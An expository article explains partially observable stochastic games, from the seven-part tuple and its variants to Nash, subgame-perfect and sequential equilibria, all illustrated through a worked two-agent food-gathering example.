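# Partially Observable Stochastic Games and the Assumption of a Fixed Set of Players

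## What a partially observable stochastic game is

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) is a mathematical model of several agents who act over time in a world that each sees only in part. At every step, each agent receives a private observation and chooses an action. The actions, together with chance, change the state of the world, and each agent receives its own reward. Examples include card games, cars at a junction, and traders who see prices but not each other's orders. "Agent" is the computer science term for what game theorists usually call a "player".

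Partially observable stochastic games extend the model in Lloyd Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953), in which players observe the full state. *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein, 2004) gave the partially observable version the form that later work usually cites. Its definition starts with a finite set of agents, and almost every later part refers back to that set. This works for a card game with the same players throughout, but in other settings the decision makers change. *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Precup and Perkins, 2026) gives the examples of cells dividing and companies spinning off divisions. How far the model can accommodate such cases depends on what each of its parts does.

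### From one agent to several

A simple example has one person and one patch of wild food. Each day the patch is rich or poor, and the person either gathers or waits. The effort of gathering subtracts 2.4 from the person's payoff, and the food adds 6 if the patch is rich and nothing if it is poor. If anyone gathers from a rich patch, it is poor the next day. Otherwise the patch doesn't change, so a poor patch stays poor forever.

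If the person can see the condition of the patch, this is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a single agent making repeated decisions. Its state is a full description of the world at one step, in this case "rich" or "poor". The reward is the number the agent receives at a step: 3.6 for gathering from a rich patch, −2.4 for gathering from a poor one, and 0 for waiting. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action.

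"Markov" means that once we know today's state and action, knowing more about the past does not improve the forecast for tomorrow. The patch meets this condition. It would not if it recovered exactly three days after a harvest and its only states were "rich" and "poor", because the forecast would then depend on how long ago the harvest took place. Adding the missing fact to the state ("poor, two days to go") fixes this. A modeller can always make such a fix, in the extreme by including the whole past in the state. The Markov condition therefore restricts how a modeller describes the state more than what the modeller can describe, though meeting it this way requires more states.

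An agent that acts over many steps also has to weigh rewards that arrive at different times. Over a fixed number of steps (the horizon), it can simply add them up. Without a last step the sum may be infinite, so the agent usually multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. It then maximises the expected value of its return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. If no reward is larger than M in absolute value, the return cannot be larger than M/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 and rewards of at most 3.6, the bound is 72. The patch yields only once, so it could never give that much, but the theory only requires the bound to be finite. γ can also be interpreted as the probability that the process continues for another step. A gatherer who has a 5 per cent chance each day of having to leave for good should plan exactly like one who discounts at 0.95.

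Suppose that the person cannot see the patch from home and has only a signal, good or bad, that is right with probability 0.8. The model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent now acts on its belief, the probability it assigns to each state, instead of on the state itself. If the patch starts out rich with probability 1/2, then by Bayes' rule the probability that it is rich is 0.8 after a good signal and 0.2 after a bad one. On a single day, gathering is worthwhile if six times that probability exceeds 2.4, so the agent needs to be more than 40 per cent sure that the patch is rich. Gathering is worth 0.8 × 6 − 2.4 = 2.4 on average after a good signal and 0.2 × 6 − 2.4 = −1.2 after a bad one. A lone agent needs only this belief from the past, so theorists treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs.

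This reduction fails when a second gatherer joins the same patch. If both gather from a rich patch, they split the 6, and a harvest by either one leaves both with a poor patch the next day. Each gets its own signal and can't see the other's signal or action. Rewards and the next state now depend on the joint action, a list with one action for each agent. This two-agent version is the gatherers' game, the smallest case that uses every part of a POSG.

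### The definition, part by part

In a companion version of the 2004 paper, under the same title, Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues define a POSG as a tuple (an ordered list) of seven parts, ⟨I, S, {b₀}, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}⟩.

| Symbol | Part | In the gatherers' game |
|---|---|---|
| I | a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to n | {1, 2} |
| S | a finite set of states | {rich, poor} |
| b₀ | the probabilities of the initial states | rich 1/2, poor 1/2 |
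| Aᵢ | a finite set of actions for agent i | {gather, wait} for each agent |
| Oᵢ | a finite set of observations for agent i | {good, bad} for each agent |
| P | the probability of each next state and joint observation, given the state and the joint action | the harvest rule, then signals that are right with probability 0.8 |
| Rᵢ | a reward for agent i, given the state and the joint action | the share of the yield, less 2.4 for gathering |

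The set I fixes the length of every list in the game. With two agents, joint actions and joint observations each have two entries, and there are two reward functions. Without I, the set of joint actions A = A₁ × … × Aₙ is undefined, and so are P and every Rᵢ, because they take a joint action as input.

States carry the effects of one step over to the next. Game theorists call a game without states a normal-form game. Each agent chooses once, and these choices determine the payoffs but can't affect a later step, because there is no state to carry their effects.

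An agent needs the initial distribution b₀ to interpret a signal. Suppose a single gatherer receives a good signal. If rich patches are as common as poor ones, the patch is rich with probability 0.8 and gathering is worthwhile. If only one patch in ten is rich, the same signal gives a probability of 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. This is below the 0.4 that gathering requires, so the agent should stay at home.

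Action sets may differ from agent to agent. An agent with only one action is still in the game and may collect rewards, but it has no decisions to make. The number of joint actions is the product of the sizes of the action sets, so if each gatherer has two actions, there are 4 joint actions for two gatherers and 1,024 for ten. The number doesn't always grow exponentially with the number of agents, though writers on the subject often state that it does. *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* (2021), by the research group UoE Agents, gives the counterexample of a power plant with 1,000 control variables, each with k possible values. However many agents divide those variables among themselves, the number of joint actions stays at k to the power of 1,000. The number grows when new agents bring new controls, as each new gatherer does.

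Each agent receives private information as observations from its own set, so one agent may see a great deal and another almost nothing. An agent whose observation set contains a single element learns nothing during play and can only follow a sequence of actions it planned beforehand.

P gives the probabilities of the next state and the players' observations. It is Markovian in the sense explained above, since it takes only the present state and joint action as input. The state probabilities allow an action to have effects beyond the current step. The observation probabilities give signals their content, so that a signal called "good" is more than a label with no information.

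For the gatherers, P is simple. The current state and who gathered determine the next state, and each agent's signal about that next state is right with probability 0.8, independently of the other's. If the patch is rich, agent 1 gathers and agent 2 waits, the patch will be poor tomorrow. Both agents will then see "bad" with probability 0.64, only agent 1 will with probability 0.16, only agent 2 will with probability 0.16, and both will see "good" with probability 0.04. In full, P consists of 64 numbers, eight for each of the eight combinations of a state and a joint action, and many of them are zero.

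That leaves the reward functions. The two agents have the same one with the roles exchanged, so a single table covers both.

| State and own action | The other gathers | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| rich, gather | 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 | 6 − 2.4 = 3.6 |
| rich, wait | 0 | 0 |
| poor, gather | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| poor, wait | 0 | 0 |

Without rewards, the agents would have no reason to prefer one choice to another. As Bernstein and colleagues point out, the rewards alone also determine whether agents compete or cooperate. The gatherers do some of both. Each would rather have a rich patch to itself, but a shared harvest still leaves each slightly better off than staying at home. Both lose if they wear themselves out on a poor patch.

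In the seven-part tuple, an observation follows an action, so there is none before the first action. But the gatherers look at their signals in the morning and then decide. In their game, chance therefore draws the condition of the patch from b₀ and gives each agent a signal about it, by the same 0.8 rule, before anyone acts. Adding a dummy opening step has the same effect and leaves the tuple as it stands. This step has two "night" states, one for each condition of the patch, in which actions change nothing and earn nothing. The first morning's signals arrive at the end of the night. The extra step delays every reward by one step, which, with discounting, does not change how policies compare.

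### One step of play

Suppose the patch is rich on the first morning, agent 1 sees a good signal, and agent 2 sees a bad one. This combination has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08.

The agents now choose at the same time, meaning that neither agent knows the other's choice when it makes its own. Agent 1 gathers and agent 2 waits, so the joint action is (gather, wait). The reward functions take the current state and this joint action and return 3.6 for agent 1 and 0 for agent 2.

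Chance then draws the next state and the next pair of signals jointly from P. The patch becomes poor. Suppose agent 2 now sees "good" while agent 1 sees "bad", which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Agent 2 has had a bad signal followed by a good one and does not know that agent 1 has been to the patch. Agent 1 knows that the patch is empty, whatever its signal. Both agents then choose again, and the cycle repeats until the horizon, or forever if there is none.

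Agents that observe their rewards can learn from them. A gatherer who earns 0.6, for example, can infer that the patch was rich and that someone else was there. In the standard treatment, agents cannot act on their rewards unless the modeller includes them in the observations. In the gatherers' game, including them would not change what an agent knows about the patch from then on, because an agent who has gathered already knows that the patch will be poor, and one who waits always earns 0.

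### Variants of the definition

The tuple varies slightly across papers published since 2004. Most of the differences are cosmetic, but some change what a modeller can express without adding states.

The most common change is to split P into two functions. *POSGGym*, a software library of POSG test problems by Schwartz, Newbury and colleagues, uses a transition function T for the next state and a joint observation function Z that depends on the joint action and that next state. The product of T and Z is P. Under this split, observations cannot depend directly on the previous state. For example, a gatherer might be able to tell only whether the patch has got worse since yesterday, which depends on the patch's condition on both days. The original P can represent this observation directly, but the split form can do so only if the modeller includes yesterday's condition in today's state.

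Sharma and colleagues give each agent its own observation function, Zᵢ. On the natural reading, the agents' errors are then independent given the functions' inputs. This holds for the gatherers by construction. It would fail if a morning fog could cause both of them to make errors together, and the modeller would then have to add the fog to the state.

In Sharma and colleagues' model for changing populations, each Zᵢ depends only on the state and no longer on actions. The gatherers' signals fit this model because they depend only on the patch's current condition. One agent's action can then affect another's observations only through the state. For agent 2 to find footprints at the patch, the model needs a state such as "poor, with footprints".

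The papers also treat discounting differently. Bernstein and colleagues don't use it, since they consider only games with a finite horizon and add up the rewards. Schwartz and colleagues introduce the discount factor γ with the agents' objective, outside the tuple. Sharma and colleagues include γ in the tuple, strictly between 0 and 1, so if the two gatherers at the patch were more patient, they would be playing a different game. Their tuple also has no b₀, because they evaluate policies separately from every possible starting state. This works for agents who can see the state, but agents who can't see it still need initial probabilities, as the one-in-ten patch illustrates.

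Some methods don't need the probabilities written out. Schwartz and colleagues combine the transition, observation and reward functions into a generative model, a simulator that takes a state and a joint action and returns one random sample of the next state, observations and rewards. A simulator is often all that anyone can build for a large environment, though it doesn't help for a patch with 64 numbers.

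### Familiar models as special cases

Several better-known models turn up when one restricts the tuple.

| Restriction | Resulting model | The gatherers' game under that restriction |
|---|---|---|
| one agent | POMDP | one gatherer with a noisy signal |
| one agent who sees the state | MDP | one gatherer who sees the patch |
| all agents see the state and past actions | stochastic game | two gatherers who see the patch and each other |
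| all agents share one reward function | Dec-POMDP | two gatherers who pool the harvest |
| a shared reward function and full observation | multi-agent MDP | two who pool the harvest and see everything |
| a single state and a single step | normal-form game | one day at a patch that is always rich |

Full observation requires more than seeing the patch: each agent's observation must contain both the state and the joint action that led to it, so that all agents share the same history. With full observation, the model is a stochastic game, which Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe as the first general dynamic model of a game. Much of the machine-learning literature calls it a Markov game and credits it to a 1994 paper. UoE Agents trace both names to Shapley's model.

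Shapley's version was narrower than the name now suggests. It had two players, with one player's gain being the other's loss, and finite sets of states and actions. At every step, and for every pair of choices, there was some chance that the game would end (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Stochastic game*). *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) shows that this stopping rule bounds the expected total gain or loss. If M is the largest payoff in absolute value and s is the smallest stopping probability, the bound is M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M/s. This is the earlier bound for discounted rewards with s in place of 1 − γ. The stopping rule keeps infinite sums finite, as discounting does in later papers.

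Shapley proved that under these conditions both players have optimal strategies that are stationary, meaning that a player's choice depends only on the current state and not on earlier play. Others later removed the restrictions. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* covers two-player games that never end, which reduce to the one-agent decision process when one player is a dummy. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits Fink with the extension to many players whose rewards can be related in any way. The gatherers' game under full observation has two partly opposed players and no stopping rule, so it is a stochastic game in this wider sense but not in Shapley's.

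If all agents have the same reward function, the POSG is a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, the standard model of a team whose members cannot share their observations. For example, if the two gatherers share their proceeds, their common reward is the sum of their individual rewards. When the patch is rich, this reward is 3.6 if one member goes and 1.2 if both go, because the second trip subtracts 2.4 from the reward and brings in nothing extra. The team does best by sending exactly one member when the patch is rich and nobody otherwise. But neither member knows the other's signal, so both may set out on the same morning, or both may stay at home, even though they want the same outcome.

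Bernstein and colleagues test their method on a problem of this kind. Two radio nodes share a channel that can carry only one message at a time, so their messages collide if both send at once. Each node can hold one waiting message. After a successful transmission, the space refills with probability 0.9 at one node and 0.1 at the other. Both nodes earn 1 whenever a message gets through, and after each step each node receives a noisy signal of whether one did. When both start with a message waiting, the best pair of plans for four steps earns an average of 3.89 out of a possible 4. Good plans made in advance can evidently replace a lot of communication, at least in a problem as regular as this one.

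### Histories, policies and why the past matters

An agent's history is everything it has observed and done so far. Schwartz and colleagues write it as an alternating string of observations and actions that begins and ends with an observation, which matches the convention for the gatherers' first signal. A policy, or strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. A deterministic policy assigns probability 1 to a single action after each history. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, if the agent can see it, or otherwise on the latest observation.

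Under the definition, an agent remembers its whole history, which game theorists call perfect recall. An agent with a deterministic policy needs to remember only its observations, because it can work out its past actions from them. Its policy is therefore a tree that branches at each observation and has an action at each node, which Bernstein and colleagues call a policy tree. The number of possible policies grows quickly with the length of the game. A gatherer who plays for one day has 4 deterministic policies, one for each way of responding to two signals. Over two days, there are 6 signal sequences to respond to and 64 policies. Over three days, there are 14 sequences and 16,384 policies.

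Stationary strategies are good enough in Shapley's game, but today's signal alone is not enough for a gatherer. A two-day example shows why. Suppose for simplicity that agent 2 never gathers, and consider agent 1 on the second morning.

| Agent 1's history | Probability that the patch is rich | Average reward for gathering today |
|---|---|---|
| good, gather, good | 0 | −2.4 |
| good, wait, good | 0.94 | 3.25 |
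| good, wait, bad | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| bad, wait, bad | 0.06 | −2.05 |

The first two histories both end in a good signal but call for opposite actions. An agent that gathered yesterday knows that today's good signal is false, while an agent that waited has two good signals that support each other. The last two histories both end in a bad signal. After one good and one bad signal, the evidence cancels out and the patch is as likely to be rich as it was at the start, which is enough to make the trip worthwhile. After two bad signals, the trip is not worthwhile. A policy that depends only on today's signal must treat both histories in a pair the same way, so it is wrong for at least one history in each pair. An agent that could see the state could ignore the past, but this agent has to infer what it can about the state from its past actions and signals.

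These figures assume that agent 1 knows b₀ and P. Game theorists normally assume this, and they usually assume that the agent knows the rest of the tuple too, including the other agents' reward functions and the list of players. Researchers who study learning agents tend to assume instead that the agent knows little beyond its available actions and has to learn from experience how informative its signals are.

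Once agent 2 may gather too, agent 1 cannot work out its belief from its history and the tuple alone, because the belief also depends on agent 2's policy. After the earlier history "good, wait, good", the patch is rich with probability 0.94 if agent 2 never gathers. If agent 2 gathers whenever its own signal is good, a rich patch has probably gone by the second morning, and the probability drops to 0.43. If agent 2 gathers every day, the probability is 0.

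Here the reduction to beliefs about the state no longer works. Bernstein and colleagues note that the agents in a POSG have no shared belief state, since each can have a different one. In their treatment, an agent has beliefs about both the state and the plans the other agents may be following. Schwartz and colleagues also include the other agents' histories, and give the example of a driver who sees another car barely slow down before a junction. The first driver learns something about how the other one drives and can keep a greater distance from then on. The other driver is also forming beliefs, and some models explicitly represent beliefs about beliefs, down to a chosen depth.

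The same dependence affects what an agent can sensibly aim for. Papers on learning in games often state the task only as "each agent maximises its own expected return". UoE Agents object that this is not yet a well-posed problem, and the gathering example supports their objection. In a one-day game, gathering after a good signal earns 2.4 on average if the other agent never gathers and exactly 0 if the other agent always does. Agent 1's policy has no definite value until one also specifies agent 2's. A solution therefore has to be a condition on the whole list of policies. The condition game theorists try first is the Nash equilibrium, a list from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy.

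## Equilibrium as the solution of the game

To state the Nash condition exactly, one needs to know what a whole list of policies, π = (π₁, …, πₙ), is worth to each agent. Agent i's value is its expected discounted return when everyone follows the list:

Vᵢ(π) = E[Rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γRᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ²Rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + …]

Here sₜ is the state and aₜ the joint action at step t. The expectation averages over the chance draws from b₀ and P and over any randomness in the policies. If the game has a last step, the sum stops there and γ can be 1. Let π₋ᵢ stand for everyone's policies except agent i's. Then π is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every policy πᵢ′ that agent i could follow instead,

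Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ).

An approximate equilibrium is often good enough. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (Sang and Maheshwari, 2026) defines equilibrium for hidden-state games this way, with ε = 0 as the exact case.

### The case for equilibrium

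The usual defence of equilibrium starts with agreements that nobody can enforce. Suppose the agents can talk before the game and agree on policies. If those policies are not an equilibrium, at least one agent does better by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, call equilibrium policies self-enforcing for this reason. They contrast these policies with plans that have to work against anything the other agents might do, and consider such plans too cautious.

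The gatherers' game is an example of this. A gatherer who plans for the worst on a single day must allow for a rival who goes to the patch whatever its signal. Against that rival, a trip after a good signal is worth exactly 0, so the cautious gatherer has no reason to go. But a rival who cares about its own reward would never go to the patch after a bad signal.

A related argument supposes that a theory of rational play predicts one list of policies and that the agents know the theory. If the list is not an equilibrium, at least one agent who believes the theory has a reason to deviate, so the prediction defeats itself. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) similarly describes the game theorist's view of an equilibrium as a consistent account of rational agents that does not guarantee any agents will reach it.

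Equilibrium also extends the idea of an optimal policy. A single agent has no other policies to hold fixed, so its policy meets the Nash condition exactly when it is optimal. With several agents, the same test applies to each in turn while the others' policies stay fixed. The other agents then behave like part of the environment, and agent i faces a one-agent problem. Garrido-Merchán shows that this problem is an MDP if the others respond only to a state that everyone sees. If they respond to private memories, it is a POMDP whose hidden state includes those memories.

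### The gatherers on a single day

In the one-day gatherers' game, a natural candidate is for both agents to gather after a good signal and wait after a bad one. To test it, hold agent 2 to this policy and work out what agent 1 earns by gathering. After a good signal, agent 1 believes that the patch is rich with probability 0.8. If it is rich, agent 2 also has a good signal with probability 0.8 and takes half the food. Otherwise agent 1 gets all 6. The trip is worth

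0.8 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 6) − 2.4 = 0.48.

After a bad signal, the patch is rich with probability only 0.2, and the trip is worth 0.2 × 3.6 − 2.4 = −1.68. Waiting earns 0, so agent 1 should follow the candidate policy. Agent 2 is in the same position, so the pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium.

| Agent 2's policy | Agent 1's reward for gathering after a good signal | Agent 1's reward for gathering after a bad signal |
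|---|---|---|
| never gather | 2.4 | −1.2 |
| gather only after a good signal | 0.48 | −1.68 |
| always gather | 0 | −1.8 |

No other equilibrium exists. Gathering after a bad signal loses at least 1.2 whatever the other agent does, so in equilibrium neither agent does it. Since the other agent stays at home after a bad signal, gathering after a good one earns at least 0.48, so both agents gather after a good signal.

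The outcome is poor for both agents. Each has a good signal half the time, so each earns 0.24 on average. If agent 2 never went, agent 1 would earn 1.2, so agent 2's trips earn it only 0.24 but reduce agent 1's earnings by 0.96. Both would prefer to toss a coin the evening before and let only the winner go if its signal is good, which gives each an expected 0.6 before the toss. But a loser who gets a good signal in the morning can earn 0.48 by going anyway, so this arrangement is not self-enforcing.

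### Games with a last day

Equilibrium would be of little use as a solution if many games had none. The proof that a POSG with a finite horizon has an equilibrium starts by writing the game as a tree, called an extensive-form game. Each node is a complete record of what has happened so far, including the hidden state, and each branch is an action or a chance event. Nodes that the agent to move cannot tell apart form an information set, which here contains all the nodes at which that agent has the same history. Only one agent moves at a time in a tree, so simultaneous choices are represented by having the agents move in a fixed order and hiding the earlier moves from the later movers.

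In the one-day gatherers' game, chance first picks one of eight combinations of a patch and two signals. Agent 1 gathers or waits, and then agent 2 gathers or waits without seeing what agent 1 did, so there are 32 possible endings. Agent 2 moves at 16 nodes but has only two information sets, one for each signal it can receive. Conversely, Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues show in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* that any tree whose players remember everything and whose moves fit on a common clock comes from unrolling some game of this kind.

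Because the tree is finite, each agent has finitely many deterministic policies. Treating the choice of a whole policy as a single action turns the tree into a normal-form game, with finitely many strategies per player and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* proves that such a game always has an equilibrium if players may randomise. Randomising is sometimes necessary. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so for any fixed pair of choices, the losing player would do better by switching.

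One proof that a Nash equilibrium exists uses best replies. Given any list of randomised strategies, one for each player, every player has at least one best reply, and any mixture of a player's best replies is also a best reply. If a sequence of lists converges and the best replies to them converge too, the limit of the replies is a best reply to the limit of the lists. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that there is a list in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others, which is a Nash equilibrium.

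This leaves a gap, because each of Nash's players randomises only once, drawing a complete deterministic policy before the game and following it throughout. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. An agent in a POSG makes a fresh random choice at each history, which they call a behaviour strategy. Harold Kuhn's 1953 theorem closes the gap for players with perfect recall by showing that, for every mixed strategy, there is a behaviour strategy that gives every outcome the same probability, whatever the other players do. At any given history, the behaviour strategy's probability for an action is the probability that the drawn policy chooses it, given that the policy would have chosen all the player's earlier actions in that history.

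For example, suppose a gatherer draws one of two plans with equal probability: go on day 1 only, or go on day 2 only. The matching behaviour strategy is to toss a coin on day 1 to decide whether to go, and then to go on day 2 only after staying at home on day 1. An agent that couldn't remember day 1 would have to toss a coin on both days. It would go on both days with probability 1/4 and on neither day with probability 1/4.

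Without perfect recall, there may be no equilibrium in behaviour strategies. Wichardt (2008), in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*, gave the counterexample, and Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, recast it as a penalty shoot-out. The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before the kick, having forgotten the first choice. The shot works only if the two choices match, and the goalkeeper has to guess the side. Neither player can favour a side in equilibrium, because the other would exploit it. But if the shooter tosses a coin both times, the choices often differ, so always choosing left would raise the shooter's payoff from 0 to 1. The goalkeeper would then always jump left.

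The shoot-out does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which the shooter chooses at random, in advance, between shooting left both times and shooting right both times. Tewolde and colleagues set it aside because sticking to such a plan is a kind of memory. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) changes the solution concept instead. It treats a forgetful player as several selves and proves that every finite game has an equilibrium among the selves.

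The agents in a POSG remember everything, so the counterexample is relevant only when a modeller restricts their memory. Garrido-Merchán points out that an agent whose policy uses only the latest observation has imperfect recall, so Kuhn's theorem no longer covers it.

### Games without a last day

In a discounted game with no horizon, the tree never ends and the agents have infinitely many deterministic policies, so Nash's theorem does not apply directly. *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* (Fink, 1964) proves that such a game has an equilibrium in stationary policies if everyone sees the state.

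The proof starts from an arbitrary list of stationary policies. For each agent, it takes a guess at the game's value to that agent from each state tomorrow, and computes the best the agent can do from each state today while the others follow the list. Because tomorrow's value is discounted, this calculation multiplies any error in the guess by at most γ. Repeating it therefore converges to a single set of values, which no policy can beat against the others on the list. The stationary policies that achieve these values are the best replies to the list, and Kakutani's theorem again gives a list that is a best reply to itself.

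The agents lose nothing here by restricting the search to stationary policies. If everyone else responds only to the current state, the remaining agent faces an MDP, which always has an optimal stationary policy. For instance, if the gatherers can see the patch, both gather when it is rich and wait when it is poor. A gatherer who waits at a rich patch gives up 0.6 today and finds the patch empty tomorrow.

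Fink's players choose "with knowledge of the state". If the state is hidden, an equilibrium still exists, but in general the policies must depend on the whole history. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, give the argument for a game between an agent and an adversary who distorts what the agent observes. They cut the game off after N steps, which gives a finite tree with an equilibrium, and then let N grow.

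This works because of continuity and compactness. Continuity means that policies that agree for a long time have almost the same value, because discounting makes later rewards count for little. With γ = 0.95 and rewards of at most 3.6, everything from day 200 onwards adds at most 72 × 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.0025. An equilibrium of the 200-day game, continued in any way, is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium of the endless game with ε of about 0.005. A policy consists of a few probabilities for each of countably many histories, so by compactness any infinite sequence of policy lists has a subsequence that converges at every history. As the length N of the finite game grows, ε shrinks to 0, and the limit of a convergent subsequence of these equilibria is an exact equilibrium of the endless game.

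Kaplowitz and colleagues consider two players with opposed interests and use the minimax theorem for the finite games. If Nash's theorem replaces the minimax theorem, the same steps cover any number of agents with any rewards. *The Modified Stochastic Games* (2017) outlines a more direct method for many players, which applies a fixed-point theorem to the infinite game itself. This method requires only that the space of mixed strategies is compact and that payoffs are continuous, and concave in each player's own strategy.

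When the state is hidden, an equilibrium also depends on the initial probabilities b₀. If only one patch in ten is rich, the gatherers' equilibrium is for both to stay at home, whatever signals they receive. An agent cannot always avoid this dependence by choosing a better policy. In 2020, Huan Zhang and colleagues described a game in which no memoryless policy has the best guaranteed return from every starting state. Kaplowitz and colleagues show that, in the same game, no policy with full memory does either.

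### Why stationary policies no longer suffice

Fink's argument fails here because the best replies to stationary policies are not themselves stationary. Even if agent 2 responds only to today's signal, agent 1 can't see the patch, so its best reply uses its memory of earlier signals and trips. The set of stationary policies may therefore contain no fixed point. *Mean-Field Games With Finitely Many Players* (2022) gives an example in which players with a limited view of the state have no perfect equilibrium (one that holds from every starting point) in stationary policies.

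Forbidding the agents to use their memory doesn't solve the problem, because averaging two stationary policies does not average their results. Suppose a gatherer tosses a coin once to decide whether to visit a rich patch every day or never. The patch then has a one-half chance of ever being visited. The stationary policy halfway between the two is to toss a coin every morning, and under that policy the gatherer is practically certain to visit the patch eventually. The proof therefore can't rely on a mixture of best replies being a best reply.

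If the agents share all their information, the game can again have a stationary equilibrium, though in a different form. In *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014), two players see each other's past actions and the same signal about a hidden state. They therefore always hold the same belief about the state, whatever policies they follow. This belief can take the place of the state, and the discounted game has an equilibrium in which choices depend only on the current belief.

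Sang and Maheshwari extend the idea to agents who also have private information. Their new state is a public belief, which gives the probabilities of each state and of each combination of private information, based on what everyone knows. Instead of an action, each agent chooses a rule that assigns an action to each set of private information it might have. If old information also loses relevance quickly enough, the agents can keep only the most recent information, and an equilibrium of this simplified game is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the original.

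The method assumes that the public belief does not depend on the agents' policies. This assumption fails for the gatherers. The only information they share is the date, and the probability that the patch is rich on the second morning depends on how readily they went on the first.

### Empty threats and unexamined mistakes

The Nash condition tests a policy only by its average result, so what the policy prescribes after histories that never occur doesn't affect whether it passes. A Nash equilibrium can therefore include an empty threat. Suppose that gathering reduces an agent's reward by 3.6 instead of 2.4 and that both agents can see that the patch is rich. Agent 1 lives nearer and chooses first, and agent 2 sees its choice. One gatherer alone earns 2.4, while two who share the patch lose 0.6 each. If agent 2's policy is to gather no matter what, agent 1's best reply is to stay at home. Agent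 2 then earns 2.4 and can't do better, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. But if agent 1 gathered anyway, agent 2 would lose 0.6 by following its policy and could avoid that loss by staying at home.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats because its policies must form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the tree that could stand as a game by itself. Once agent 1 has gone, agent 2's best choice is to wait. Agent 1 can work this out in advance, so it goes and earns 2.4.

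Subgame perfection rules out few equilibria in games with private signals. A subgame must begin at a node the agent to move can identify with certainty, and if it contains one node of an information set, it must contain them all. In the gatherers' game with signals, neither agent ever learns what the other saw on the first morning. Every node at which someone moves therefore shares an information set with nodes elsewhere in the tree, so the only subgame is the whole game and every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect.

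The two-day version, at the original cost of 2.4, has a flaw that neither test detects. Suppose both agents follow their signals on day 1 and stay at home on day 2, and we add up their rewards. An agent who went on day 1 knows that the patch is now empty. One who stayed at home had a bad signal, and even a good signal on day 2 raises the probability that the patch is rich to only 0.14. After a good first signal, waiting to look again the next day is worth at most 0.06, compared with 0.48 for going at once. Neither agent can gain by changing only its own policy, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

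But suppose an agent stays at home by mistake after a good first signal and then gets another good one. The patch is rich with probability 0.43. If it is, the other agent did not go on day 1 and will not go today, so a trip is worth about 0.19. The policy still keeps the agent at home. The Nash condition does not rule out this suboptimal choice because an agent that follows its policy never reaches that history.

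David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced sequential equilibrium in 1982 to deal with such cases. Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, describe its aim as optimal play both on and off the path that the equilibrium policies produce. A sequential equilibrium consists of policies and beliefs, where the beliefs give the probability of each node in every information set. Each agent's policy must be optimal from every information set onwards, given its beliefs there. The beliefs must also be consistent with the policies, meaning that they are the limit of what Bayes' rule gives when agents make every possible mistake with a probability that shrinks to zero. In the two-day game, the policies can meet these conditions if one instruction is changed so that an agent who has waited through two good signals goes on day 2. The agents' usual behaviour and their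 average reward of 0.24 stay the same. Every finite game with perfect recall has at least one sequential equilibrium.

### Separating public from private observations

Sequential equilibrium sets a condition on every decision, but it does not divide a long game into smaller ones. That requires knowing what the agents know in common, so Kovařík and colleagues propose the factored-observation stochastic game, a POSG in which each observation has a private part and a public part. All agents receive the public part, and all know that the others have received it. Laying a card face up or speaking aloud to a group creates public information.

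The distinction matters even when everyone knows the same facts. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, a traveller and a friend both know that the friend would happily come to the airport. The traveller should probably still take a taxi unless they have talked about it.

We can group the nodes of the tree by the sequence of public observations that led to them. Every agent can tell these groups apart, so no information set spans two of them. Everything that can follow a given public sequence forms a public subgame. Unlike an ordinary subgame, it has several possible starting nodes, whose probabilities depend on the policies the agents have followed so far.

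Suppose, for example, that both gatherers can see who sets out each morning, but their signals stay private. The two-day game at the original cost now has four public subgames on the second day, one for each joint action on the first. If anyone went on the first day, both gatherers know the patch is empty. If nobody went, the subgame has eight possible starting points, because the patch can be rich or poor and each gatherer's first signal can have been good or bad.

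The probabilities of these starting points summarize everything the agents need to know about the past. If both agents followed their signals on day 1, both signals must have been bad, and the patch is rich with probability 0.06. A good signal on the second morning raises this only to 0.2, so both stay at home. If their policies were to wait on day 1 whatever their signals, the public record is the same but the patch is as likely to be rich as poor, and going on the second day may be worthwhile.

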